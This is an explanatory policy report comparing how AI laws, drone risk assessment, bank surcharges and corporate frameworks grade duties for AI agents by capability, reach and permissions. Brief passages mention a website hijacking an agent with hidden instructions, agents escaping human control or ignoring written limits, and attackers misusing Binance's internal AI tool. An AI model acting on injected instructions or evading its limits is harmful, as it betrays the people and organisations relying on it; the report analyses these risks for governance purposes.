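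ChatGPT's well-known designation was made under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026 and gave all three until the end of November to comply. The DSA's strictest tier begins at 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology the service uses.

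This shows that the Commission can apply a trigger based on reach, using a number that companies can check themselves. It is less useful as evidence of how the AI Act would treat a weak but popular agent, because ChatGPT has given users access to some of the world's most capable models, and many of the models behind it would meet the Act's capability test anyway. The Digital Services Act also focuses on risks such as illegal content and harm to public debate, and wasn't written for agents that make payments or change files.

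The two laws also count users differently. The AI Act counts registered users, including people who opened an account and never came back. The Digital Services Act counts active users, as does the method Röttger and colleagues proposed for measuring a model's reach.

### Breadth inside the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers breadth in more detail for models in the systemic-risk tier. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, has providers look for sources of risk in a model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deceiving people), "affordances" and other circumstances of its release.

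The affordances and circumstances cover all three parts of breadth. They include:

- access to tools and to physical systems, including critical infrastructure
- the level of human oversight
- the number of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another company's product
- interactions with other AI models and systems.

The Code requires a provider to consider people who use its model through other companies' products, who might otherwise not be counted. If a bank builds an assistant on a model and five million customers use it, the bank is one business user, and it isn't obvious that its customers are "registered end-users" of the model.

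The Code also gives examples of safeguards for these sources of risk. A provider can limit access to vetted users at first and widen it gradually as evidence comes in. The provider can also support ways to identify agents, protocols for communication between agents, and tools for monitoring incidents.

A provider whose model has ten million users and weak human oversight must consider how both affect its risks, but no number of users automatically requires a particular safeguard. The provider can therefore treat two models in the same legal tier quite differently, which partly makes up for having only one extra tier. However, this leaves much of the judgement to the provider, which has the most to lose from a strict answer. The provider of a weaker model that the Commission has not designated never has to follow this process, even if the model has a huge number of users.

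### The two hard cases under the EU test

Agent A from the previous section can break into well-defended systems, and only a few vetted researchers use it. If they are outside customers in the EU, the Act would presume that the model belongs in the stricter tier, because a model this capable will almost certainly have taken more than 10^25 operations to train. If a new technique had greatly reduced the computation needed for training, the model's benchmark results could still put it in that tier.

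The main way to avoid these rules would be to build a specialised model. The definition of a general-purpose model requires significant generality, so a program that could only attack computers might not be covered, even if it were very dangerous. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is less clear whether the rules cover a model that only its developer uses.

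The duties suit A reasonably well, since they include protection against theft. Having two hundred users instead of two hundred million does not reduce the duties. Under the Code, though, the provider can consider the small number of vetted users when it estimates the risk of misuse.

For agent B, the modest assistant with millions of users, the result depends on details that have little to do with its risk. For example, B might run on a compact model whose provider used a larger model to generate much of the training data. The computing power used to generate that data counts toward the compact model's total, so B's model might exceed 10^25 operations and enter the tier.

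Now suppose the provider's model stays below the threshold and the provider sells it to 12,000 European companies. The Act then presumes that the model has a high impact because of its reach, but this has no further effect unless the Commission designates the model. If the provider instead supplies one company whose app has five million users, the Act makes no such presumption. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have to justify the decision using the other criteria. Until the Commission designates the model, the provider has only the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

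So the EU test covers A almost automatically, but it covers B only if the Commission chooses to designate B's model. B's provider would then have to protect the model against theft, as A's provider must.

### California and the size of the developer

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written in 2025 by a group of experts convened by California's governor, compares measures that could be used to set thresholds. These are measures of the developer (such as its revenue), of cost (such as training compute), of the model (such as its results in risk evaluations) and of the model's effects (such as how many people use it). The experts thought generic thresholds based on the developer were generally undesirable. They considered training compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it was best combined with other metrics for most purposes. Risk evaluations and observed effects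 seemed promising, though the experts saw practical problems with both.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, combines compute with revenue, the kind of measure that the experts liked least. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" developers, which must also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the revenue test was added to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis records the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

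Revenue shows what a company can afford, but it is only loosely related to how many people use its models. If both companies' models exceeded the compute threshold, SB 53 would put heavier duties on a company that earned $600 million from advertising and let twenty people use its most advanced model than on one that gave an agent away to fifty million people and earned almost nothing. If the free agent ran on a model below the threshold, its developer would have no duties under the law.

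The law also leaves out the organisations that decide what an agent may do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. But customers often connect the agent to a payment system or a patient database themselves. A law that regulates only developers can hardly base its duties on what an agent may access, unless it requires developers to collect that information from their customers.

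According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million. The state laws use revenue only to define the "large" category.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has three tiers based on the developer's finances. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

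Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers must also have a licensed outside organisation continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

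Because the tiers require both revenue and spending, they have the usual weakness of an AND rule. A well-funded lab that has built something like agent A but barely started selling it could spend $20 billion in three years, earn only $40 million, and stay in the lowest tier. An established company with the same agent and the same few users would need continuous outside assessment.

The bill usually wouldn't cover Agent B. It doesn't apply if B's model took less than 10^26 operations to train, and officials could not change this later because they may only raise the thresholds. Small errors spread over millions of users also wouldn't meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon or a model escaping control.

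Deployment matters in one place, the definition of "substantial modification." The term includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new report. This trigger applies only to models above the compute threshold. The examples do not include growth in the number of users, such as from a thousand to a hundred million, though officials would write the detailed criteria.

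A proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would regulate models by hazard level instead of company finances. Federal agencies would set the levels according to the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. The plan includes no measure of how many people use a model. It considers criticality in one field, requiring AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to meet standards modelled on those for weapons.

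The plan is partly modeled on nuclear hazard categories. The US Department of Energy bases those categories largely on how much of each radioactive material a facility holds, so they reflect quantity as well as how dangerous each gram is. If the plan had followed them more closely, it would have included a measure of quantity, such as the number of users or running copies.

By early December, Congress had three major AI proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models, but differ in who tests a model, whether it needs approval before release and whether it must meet binding standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The revised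 FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The comparison mentions no duty that grows with a model's number of users or its permissions, although it does not detail the thresholds that determine which models each bill covers.

The sponsors' descriptions also emphasise capability. Senator Adam Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents MONITOR as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Representative Celeste Maloy comes a little closer to breadth in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. She wants developers of the most powerful systems to show that they have done their homework before those systems "go into wide use". She is still talking about powerful systems, and she treats wide use as a deadline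 for the checks rather than a reason for stricter ones.

SAFE could still give developers a reason to add safeguards as use of their agents grows, even without a threshold for users. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent causes $1,000 of damage once in every million tasks, a developer whose agents do a million tasks a day faces about $365,000 in claims a year, while one whose agents do a billion faces about $365 million. But this incentive works only if victims notice the harm, can trace it to the agent and find it worth suing over. Many of the small losses that a popular agent causes would not meet all three conditions.

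## How do drone and bank rules grade duties by several measures at once?

AI laws mostly rely on one or two cut-offs, but drone and bank regulators have graded duties by several measures for years. Drone rules consider both the aircraft's characteristics and the number of people it could hit, which is close to combining capability with breadth of deployment. Bank rules measure only something like breadth, but economists have studied in detail how banks respond to them.

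### How the drone rules work

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding how much an operator must prove before a flight that is too risky for the basic drone rules but doesn't need the full certification required of an airliner. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, publishes it. Version 2.5, *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), also has contributors from drone companies such as Wing and Zipline.

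The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, added this version to its guidance in September 2025. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do.

The operator first looks up a ground risk class in the table below. Each column gives upper limits for the drone's largest dimension and its top speed in metres per second, and each row gives the population density under the flight.

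| People per km² | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

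A drone has to fit within both the width and speed limits of its column. One that is half a metre wide but can fly at 40 m/s belongs in the eight-metre column, unless the operator can show by a separate calculation that it is less dangerous.

Below the row for controlled ground, where the operator keeps bystanders out, each step down the table means about ten times as many people and adds one to the class, and each step to the right also adds one. The scale is therefore roughly logarithmic, like the car-industry scales that Krisper describes. JARUS revised the values using a quantitative model of ground risk, so the table avoids some of the usual weaknesses of risk tables.

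The inputs are deliberately cautious. The speed is the fastest the drone's design allows, even if the operator plans to fly slowly, because the drone may go faster than planned once the operator loses control. The population density is that of the most crowded part of the flight area and its safety buffer. Authorities choose the maps used to find it, and EASA has drawn up guidelines on population data with the EU's research centre and statistics office. The maps can still be wrong. For example, census data can show a business district as empty because nobody lives there.

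The operator can then lower the class with mitigations. Each point off the class corresponds to cutting the risk by roughly 90%. An operator can take off one or two points by showing that most people below are under roofs the drone would not break through, and one or two by restricting when and where it flies. Posting observers to watch the ground can take off one point, and softening the impact, for instance with a parachute, can take off one or two.

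The credit depends on a mitigation's "robustness", which is the lower of two ratings, one for how well it reduces the risk and one for how certain that reduction is. A declaration from the operator is enough for low certainty. Medium certainty normally requires the operator to submit evidence, and high certainty requires the authority or a body it appoints to check the claim. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration is therefore rated low and earns no credit.

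The risk of hitting a manned aircraft has its own scale, from class a, where there are hardly any such aircraft, to class d, where there are many. This air class combines with the final ground class to give an assurance level from I to VI. In EASA's table of the combinations, each class corresponds to a level, and the higher of the two levels applies. Ground classes 3 to 7 correspond to levels II to VI, and lower ground classes to level I. Air classes a, b, c and d correspond to levels I, II, IV and VI. If the ground class is still above 7 after mitigation, the flight is outside SORA, and the operator has to change the plan or seek full certification.

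The assurance level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error. At level I, the operator has to show the authority that it meets eight of them, all at low robustness. At level VI, it must meet all 17 at high robustness. Higher levels also require stronger evidence for the drone's design. Up to level III, the authority may accept a statement from the designer. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate.

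### A heavy drone over empty land and a light one over a city

Suppose a company flies a heavy cargo drone with a seven-metre wingspan and a top speed of 50 m/s over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre. The table uses size and speed as proxies for weight, which puts this drone in the eight-metre column. At that population density, its ground class is 4. Assuming its air class is b, the flight needs assurance level III.

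Suppose another company flies a 900-gram camera drone, half a metre wide with a top speed of 19 m/s, over a city centre with 30,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground class is 6, two higher than the cargo drone's. A slow drone weighing 250 grams or less gets ground class 1 unless it flies over a crowd. If the camera drone's air class is c, again an assumption, the company needs level V and a type certificate.

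The company can reduce this in several ways:

- Most people in the city centre are indoors, and the drone is too light to break through a roof. That takes the ground class to 5 and the assurance level to IV.
- A parachute of medium robustness takes the ground class to 4. The level stays at IV, because the air risk now determines it.
- Keeping the drone within the pilot's sight lowers the air class from c to b, and the level falls to III.

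The two flights end up at the same level for very different reasons, much like agents A and B under an OR rule. However, SORA also sets a separate requirement for containment, meaning measures that stop a drone from flying away, and this depends on how many people are nearby. The cargo drone could cover nine kilometres in three minutes at top speed, so the company has to look at the land within that distance. If that land has fewer than 500 people per square kilometre on average and no very large crowds close by, low containment is enough. At 3,000 people per square kilometre, the company needs medium containment, and at 20,000 it can't make the flight at level III. For the camera drone, low containment is enough in all three cases.

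Air risk also triggers its own duties. If the pilot can't see the drone, the operator needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft in every air risk class except class a, and higher classes require a higher standard. SORA therefore uses a single level to set general safety duties and separate lists of duties for particular dangers.

### How the bank rules work

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores the world's largest banks in five categories, each worth 20% of the total:

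- size
- interconnectedness, meaning how much a bank owes to other financial firms and is owed by them
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for other banks to take over services such as payments
- complexity
- cross-border activity.

These categories contain thirteen indicators. For each one, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. It averages the indicators within each category, giving some more weight than others, and then averages the five category scores.

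A hypothetical bank might account for 3% of the sample's size, 2.5% of its interconnectedness, 4% of its substitutability, 3.5% of its complexity and 2% of its cross-border activity. Its category scores would be 300, 250, 400, 350 and 200, and its overall score would be their average, 300.

*Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) sets out the surcharges that go with the scores. The last column below gives the number of banks at each level in November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (第一财经, 2026).

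| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily. If the invented bank has €800 billion of them, it must hold €12 billion of extra capital at its score of 300. That amount would be the same at a score of 329 but would rise to €16 billion at 330.

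All five categories measure the damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The Basel Committee expressly sets this limit on the score and on any adjustment supervisors make to it. In the terms used for agents, the whole score measures breadth. Size resembles reach, interconnectedness resembles permissions, and substitutability resembles criticality.

Because the score is an average, low results in some categories can offset a high result in another. A bank with 6% of the sample's complexity and 0.1% of each of the other four categories would score (600 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 128, just under the cut-off of 130. Supervisors can add such a bank to the list by judgement, but the Committee expects them to override the scores only in rare cases.

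The choice of formula also greatly affects the surcharge. American banks face a second calculation under the Federal Reserve's own method. Migliorato (2025) reports in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* that this method gives JPMorgan double the surcharge it would have under the Basel one.

### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

For years, most of the indicators have depended on a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank just above a threshold, or about to cross it, can save billions in capital by being smaller on that day, a practice economists call window-dressing.

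Naylor and colleagues tested whether the surcharge causes banks to shrink at the end of the year, using confidential data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. They compared each bank's year-end total of over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that banks trade privately, with its totals one quarter earlier and one quarter later. Banks often shrink in December for other reasons, such as the holidays and other rules that use year-end figures. To isolate the surcharge's effect, the researchers compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away, before and after the surcharge began to take effect in 2016.

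The two groups had behaved much alike before, but afterwards the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at the end of the year. The sharpest cuts came from banks that expected to land just below a threshold. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the yearly reductions, measured by the contracts' face value, to the surcharge. That is about 5% of the world total, or half of the whole year-end fall, yet the face value of derivatives accounts for only 6.67% of a bank's score. They found a similar pattern for repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

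The cuts also change which banks face the surcharge. Naylor and colleagues cite work by Garcia and colleagues, who compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates from neighbouring quarters. Between 2014 and 2020, the cuts lowered requirements for up to 13 banks and kept three off the list. Since the scores are shares of a total, a bank that shrinks for a day also makes the others look bigger. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (2022) warns that the cuts may distort the banks' ranking as well as understate their importance overall.

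*GSIB scores and window dressing*, from the Financial Services Forum, the trade group for large American banks, disputes the evidence. The banks have an obvious interest in doing so, but the argument that year-end falls have several causes is sound, and Naylor and colleagues accept that other causes explain about half of the fall. They also find a difference between banks near a threshold and banks far from one, which is hard to explain without the surcharge.

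To remedy this, the Basel Committee (2024) consulted on using averages over the year, so that a bank would have to stay small throughout to keep a low score. In 2026, the Federal Reserve also proposed averages for certain indicators, and smaller jumps between surcharge levels to reduce the reward for ending up just below a threshold.

### What carries over to AI agents

Anyone can measure a drone's wingspan, its designer knows its top speed, and a map gives a reasonable estimate of how many people are beneath it. Nobody can measure an agent's ability in the same way. A test shows what the agent managed under particular conditions, and it may do better with different instructions. Its ability also changes when someone connects it to a new tool, whereas a drone's wingspan is fixed. Assessors therefore need to report which version and tools they tested with any capability score they give an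 agent.

Safeguards for AI agents can't use the ground-risk table's arithmetic, because the steps of a capability score don't correspond to known multiples of danger. Each step of a reach score, however, could represent ten times as many users.

SORA also leaves out many of the risks that make agents worrying. It excludes security, so it covers accidents but not deliberate attacks. It also excludes harm that builds up slowly, and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment because countries disagree about how to value it. For drones that fly together in a display, it recommends specifically examining failures they might share.

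SORA also doesn't account for how much an operator flies, so one that flies ten million hours a year could have the same assurance level as one that flies 1,000. For an AI agent with millions of users, the main concern is total use, the equivalent of those flight hours.

The bank score includes size, but its use of shares would suit agents badly. If every agent gained ten times as many users in a year, their shares and scores would stay the same while expected harm rose tenfold. Using the absolute number of users or tasks avoids this. Averaging the categories would also hide a single high score, as it does for banks.

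Several other features of these rules carry over well to agents. SORA's rule of taking the higher of two levels works without converting them to a common unit. Its treatment of mitigations would stop a developer from getting full credit for a misuse filter that nobody outside the company has checked. Regulators of agents could also average measures over a year, as bank rules do, and require disclosure. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators, though many of them never face a surcharge. A similar duty for agents would let a regulator see when a popular agent is approaching a threshold.

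A scheme for agents could combine these parts. No regulator uses the following scheme, but suppose reach scores 0 below 1,000 users, 1 from 1,000 to 9,999, and one more point for each further factor of ten. Permissions score 1 if the agent can only read, 2 if it can make reversible changes, and 3 if it can make irreversible ones. The sum is the agent's breadth level, and its final level is the higher of this and a capability level from 1 to 7. An assistant like B, with five million users and reversible changes, gets 4 + 2 = 6 for breadth. A hacking agent like A, with 200 users and irreversible changes, gets only 0 + 3 = 3, but a capability level of 6 gives it the same final level as B. Adding the scores makes sense only if each step in permissions makes a failure about ten times as harmful, which someone would have to check.

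Containment may be the most useful idea for an agent like A. A large drone over empty land gets a low ground class partly because it can't go far. A thief can copy a stolen model anywhere, so having few users is much less reassuring than having few people below a drone. The closest equivalent in SORA is a 40-metre drone over ground that the operator has cleared of bystanders. With little air traffic, the drone needs only assurance level II, but the operator must then provide the highest standard of containment. The surrounding land, up to 35 kilometres away, must also average fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, or the flight is outside SORA.

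## How do organisations decide what a capable agent may do?

A company that uses an AI agent on its own systems mostly decides for itself what the agent may do, whereas a drone operator has to satisfy an aviation authority before a risky flight. Some companies have now published how they decide. The most useful schemes distinguish what an agent can do from what the company allows it to do.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

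Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil published *Separating Capability from Permission* in July 2026. In companies, an employee who is able to do a job alone may still need a manager's approval. Their framework applies this distinction to agents, rating each one from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company lets it do |
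|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out single tasks that a person starts |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo them or some other mitigation |
| 4 | Turn a goal into a plan and complete open-ended work | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
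| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions by itself under policies that people set beforehand |

The assessor rates capability first, and that rating is a ceiling, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. The assessor then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the assessor asks again one level down, and so on to A1. If the risk is still unacceptable there, which the engineers expect to be rare, the company has to redesign the application before using it. In effect, the combination rule takes the lower of two numbers:

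allowed autonomy = min(capability level, highest level with acceptable risk)

OpenAI's framework requires more safeguards as agents become more capable, while ExxonMobil's can allow them more freedom, because it is partly meant to guard against agents attempting tasks beyond their ability. ExxonMobil's framework does less to address the risks from very capable agents. Holding such an agent at A2 limits what it is supposed to do, but the framework doesn't require stronger restrictions as capability rises, even though a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around a weak one.

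An agent's rating depends mostly on the risk question, which the framework answers using a questionnaire that ExxonMobil already had for other AI projects. Other companies may use their own questionnaires, so one company could rate an agent A2 and another could rate the same agent A4, with both following the framework correctly.

The engineers describe two systems that ExxonMobil already uses. One finds and repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. On request, a coordinating agent passes the work to specialised agents, which locate a gap, read the logs to find the cause and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is only C3, but the engineers rate the whole system C4 because the agents can plan and complete a compound job together. Rating the whole system is sensible in any capability assessment of agents, since a company that rated only the parts would underestimate what it had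 built.

ExxonMobil allows this system to operate at A3, with a human supervisor approving the important steps, because unchecked repairs could corrupt data that other systems rely on, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste a lot of computing power. The engineers saw no need for a lower level because staff can check the results against a reliable record and undo the repairs. They also consider A2 workable, with the system recommending repairs and people carrying them out.

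The other system helps oil and gas engineers, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It answers questions using reports, databases and equipment drawings, and it can calculate what size of equipment a well needs. The engineers rate it C3, because it plans and uses tools but sends each question to one specialist agent along a fixed route. They only allow it to give advice (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a bad conclusion could put workers in danger. The company also can't undo the decision once a part of the wrong size is down a well.

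Both systems operate one level below their ceiling, though the engineers say this isn't a rule and that an agent may work at its ceiling when the company understands and manages the risks well. The more capable system has more freedom because the weaker one's mistakes are harder to spot and reverse. Capability thresholds would not have accounted for this. The two cases show that people can apply the framework, but the engineers report no error or accident rates, so we can't tell how much harm it prevents.

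### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore has one framework from its government technology agency, GovTech, and another for organisations in general. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out GovTech's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, which shares the abbreviation ARC with the unrelated scheme by Liu and colleagues. The title is a little misleading, because "capabilities" here means the actions an agent can take by itself with its tools, such as running code, making payments or sending official letters. These are much closer to permissions than to ability, since connecting the same model to a bank account gives it a new "capability".

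A development team first lists its agent's capabilities and looks up each one's risks in a register. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The organisation sets a threshold for each score, and any risk that meets both needs explicit mitigation. The register groups the controls for each risk into three levels. The team must apply the first, should adopt or adapt the second, and is advised to add the third if the system is high-risk.

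Khoo and colleagues try this on two imaginary agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports, and it has 38 possible risks. One is that a malicious website hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, which scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company counts only risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it counts this one. Ten of the 38 risks count, and 17 controls apply to them. The second agent builds simple web apps for people who can't program. Of its 48 possible risks, 25 count, partly because the second company's minimum for likelihood is only 3. The totals therefore don't show how much riskier the coding agent is.

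The method produces a list of controls matched to particular risks, which is much more useful than a single overall score that would only show that an agent is dangerous. But requiring both minimums makes it an AND rule, so it misses risks that score high on one measure but fall short on the other. Under the first company's minimums, a disaster that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood needs no explicit mitigation. An organisation could fix this by requiring explicit mitigation for every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

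Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework covers any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. Neither property measures how capable the underlying model is.

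IMDA then lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Impact depends on how much error is acceptable in the field, how critical the business processes are, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, the agent's exposure to untrusted material such as web pages, and how much the organisation can see of an agent run by a supplier. IMDA provides no scores or formula, so the organisation weighs the factors itself and decides whether it can tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards.

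IMDA is more definite about the safeguards. It says an agent should get only the tools and data it needs, and its permissions should generally not exceed those of the person who authorises it. Access controls should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore a written instruction. A human should approve irreversible and high-stakes actions, and unusual ones such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. IMDA also warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system too much because it has worked well so far, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. ExxonMobil's advisory system would benefit from this tracking, since its safety depends on engineers noticing the occasional bad recommendation.

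In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates office work, built an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by a combination of how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall in the lowest tier. The agent resolves those with the user's confirmation alone, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

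Here the tier depends on the action, so one agent can work in several tiers. For an agent with a mixed job, this seems better than ExxonMobil's single level for a whole system, because a company can keep control of the security settings without supervising every password reset. I question the tier Dayos gives password resets, though. It treats them as fully reversible, but if a reset lets an impostor into an account, nobody can take back what the impostor has read.

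The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick approval, those at the middle levels get an impact assessment, and the company's systems architects review those at the highest levels where appropriate. By default, MSD also lets agents built into a supplier's software act only within that software. The supplier has probably tested them there, but may not have tested what happens when they act on other companies' systems.

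### Scoring suppliers and counting steps

The Cloud Security Alliance's method for buyers of AI services multiplies four scores. The result is meant to determine how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of more than 240 controls, applies to a service. A low-risk service needs basic security and may get fast approval. A medium-risk service needs most of the controls, including good logs and tests against deliberate attacks. A high-risk service needs nearly all the relevant controls, with an independent audit at least once a year and a way for people to take over. The buyer scores a service at first purchase, at contract renewal and after any important change.

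The Cloud Security Alliance, however, describes its three tiers through examples and gives no cut-off scores, so a buyer with a total of 12 or 24 has to guess the tier. The scale is also unclear, because the text describes five points for each factor but the scoring table has three. A company could still use the method, but it would first have to settle the scale and the cut-offs.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a simpler approach, for regulators instead of companies. It would limit the set of actions an agent may take by itself and the number it may take in a row before a human steps in. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with extreme risks such as agents escaping human control, and argues that training compute is a poor guide to these risks because much of an agent's planning skill comes from computation it does while working.

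The limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row rises to T once there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Osogami compares this to regulators accepting models trained with 10^25 operations because models trained with 10^24 have caused no serious trouble. Only actions that affect the outside world need to count, such as calling another program or messaging a person, so the limit doesn't restrict how long an agent can think. A developer or deployer would describe the permitted actions to the regulator, propose a limit and provide evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Different kinds of agent would get different limits.

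It is hard to get evidence that long sequences of actions are safe. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into 3.2 million sequences of five steps, and a determined tester might get through them all. But there are about 10^65 sequences of fifty steps, so testers can try only a tiny sample and could easily miss a rare dangerous one. Length is also a poor guide to ordinary business harm, since one payment to the wrong account may be enough. Osogami proposes leaving dangerous actions out of the permitted set altogether. That seems right, but then the list of permitted actions would provide most of the protection in an ordinary company. The human check could also become a formality if someone just clicks "continue" each time the agent stops after fifty steps.

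Osogami offers the proposal as a baseline for further work. The regulator can count the joint actions of agents that knowingly work together, but Osogami has no solution for agents that happen to help one another by chance.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and limiting an agent's agency, which they define as how rigidly it sticks to its preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. They treat all three traits as separate from intelligence. They would measure the traits from the model's internal activity and turn them down where needed. Regulators could then require low levels in sensitive fields, even for very capable systems, and set a maximum for all systems. This could complement a permissions scheme well, because it would indicate how hard an agent is likely to push against its limits, which a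 list of permissions doesn't show. The proposal is still only an idea, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing on different agents and in different fields.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 30 October, Binance wrote in its *Security Incident Update* that it suspected the thieves had got in through an engineer's laptop and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. A few days later, it said the thieves had deceived employees with fake job interviews and had also used one of Binance's own AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

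The operation began in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On 20 October, the attackers used the tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. The case is a good test of the schemes above because an internal tool has modest reach, at most one company's staff, but the systems around this one were highly critical. They could move billions of dollars of other people's money.

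Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the tool was the only new thing about the attack. The other steps, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, were classic and didn't require an AI model. If Segal is right, the thieves might well have succeeded without the tool, and the case is better evidence for strict permissions in general than for any safeguard specific to agents.

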